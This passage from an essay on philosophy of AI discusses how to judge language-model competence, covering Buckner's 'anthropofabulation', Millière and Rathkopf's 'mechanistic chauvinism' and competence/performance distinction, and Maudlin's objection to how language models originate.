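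*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related tendency to measure machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*. The statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 encourages this tendency, since participants on average scored much lower.

The second mistake, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a model's method because it isn't the human one. Millière and Rathkopf would call a model competent at addition if it used an unfamiliar procedure that worked for any numbers, but not if it had memorized a table of sums, because it couldn't then add numbers outside the table. So we know before testing a model that failure on new sums would count against it.

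They define competence as what a system can do under ideal conditions, which is a weakness because a defender of the system could then blame any failure on the conditions. They recommend looking inside the model for what caused the failure, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi network; without such evidence, blaming the conditions is only a guess.

Maudlin says he would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence than a language model, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. He therefore objects to how language models came about, not to what they are made of, although his requirement that a machine's processes resemble ours may look like mechanistic chauvinism. Millière and Rathkopf could accept that a model's origins affect how much its behaviour proves, but they would disagree if he still refused to call the model intelligent after researchers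 had found a general method inside it.
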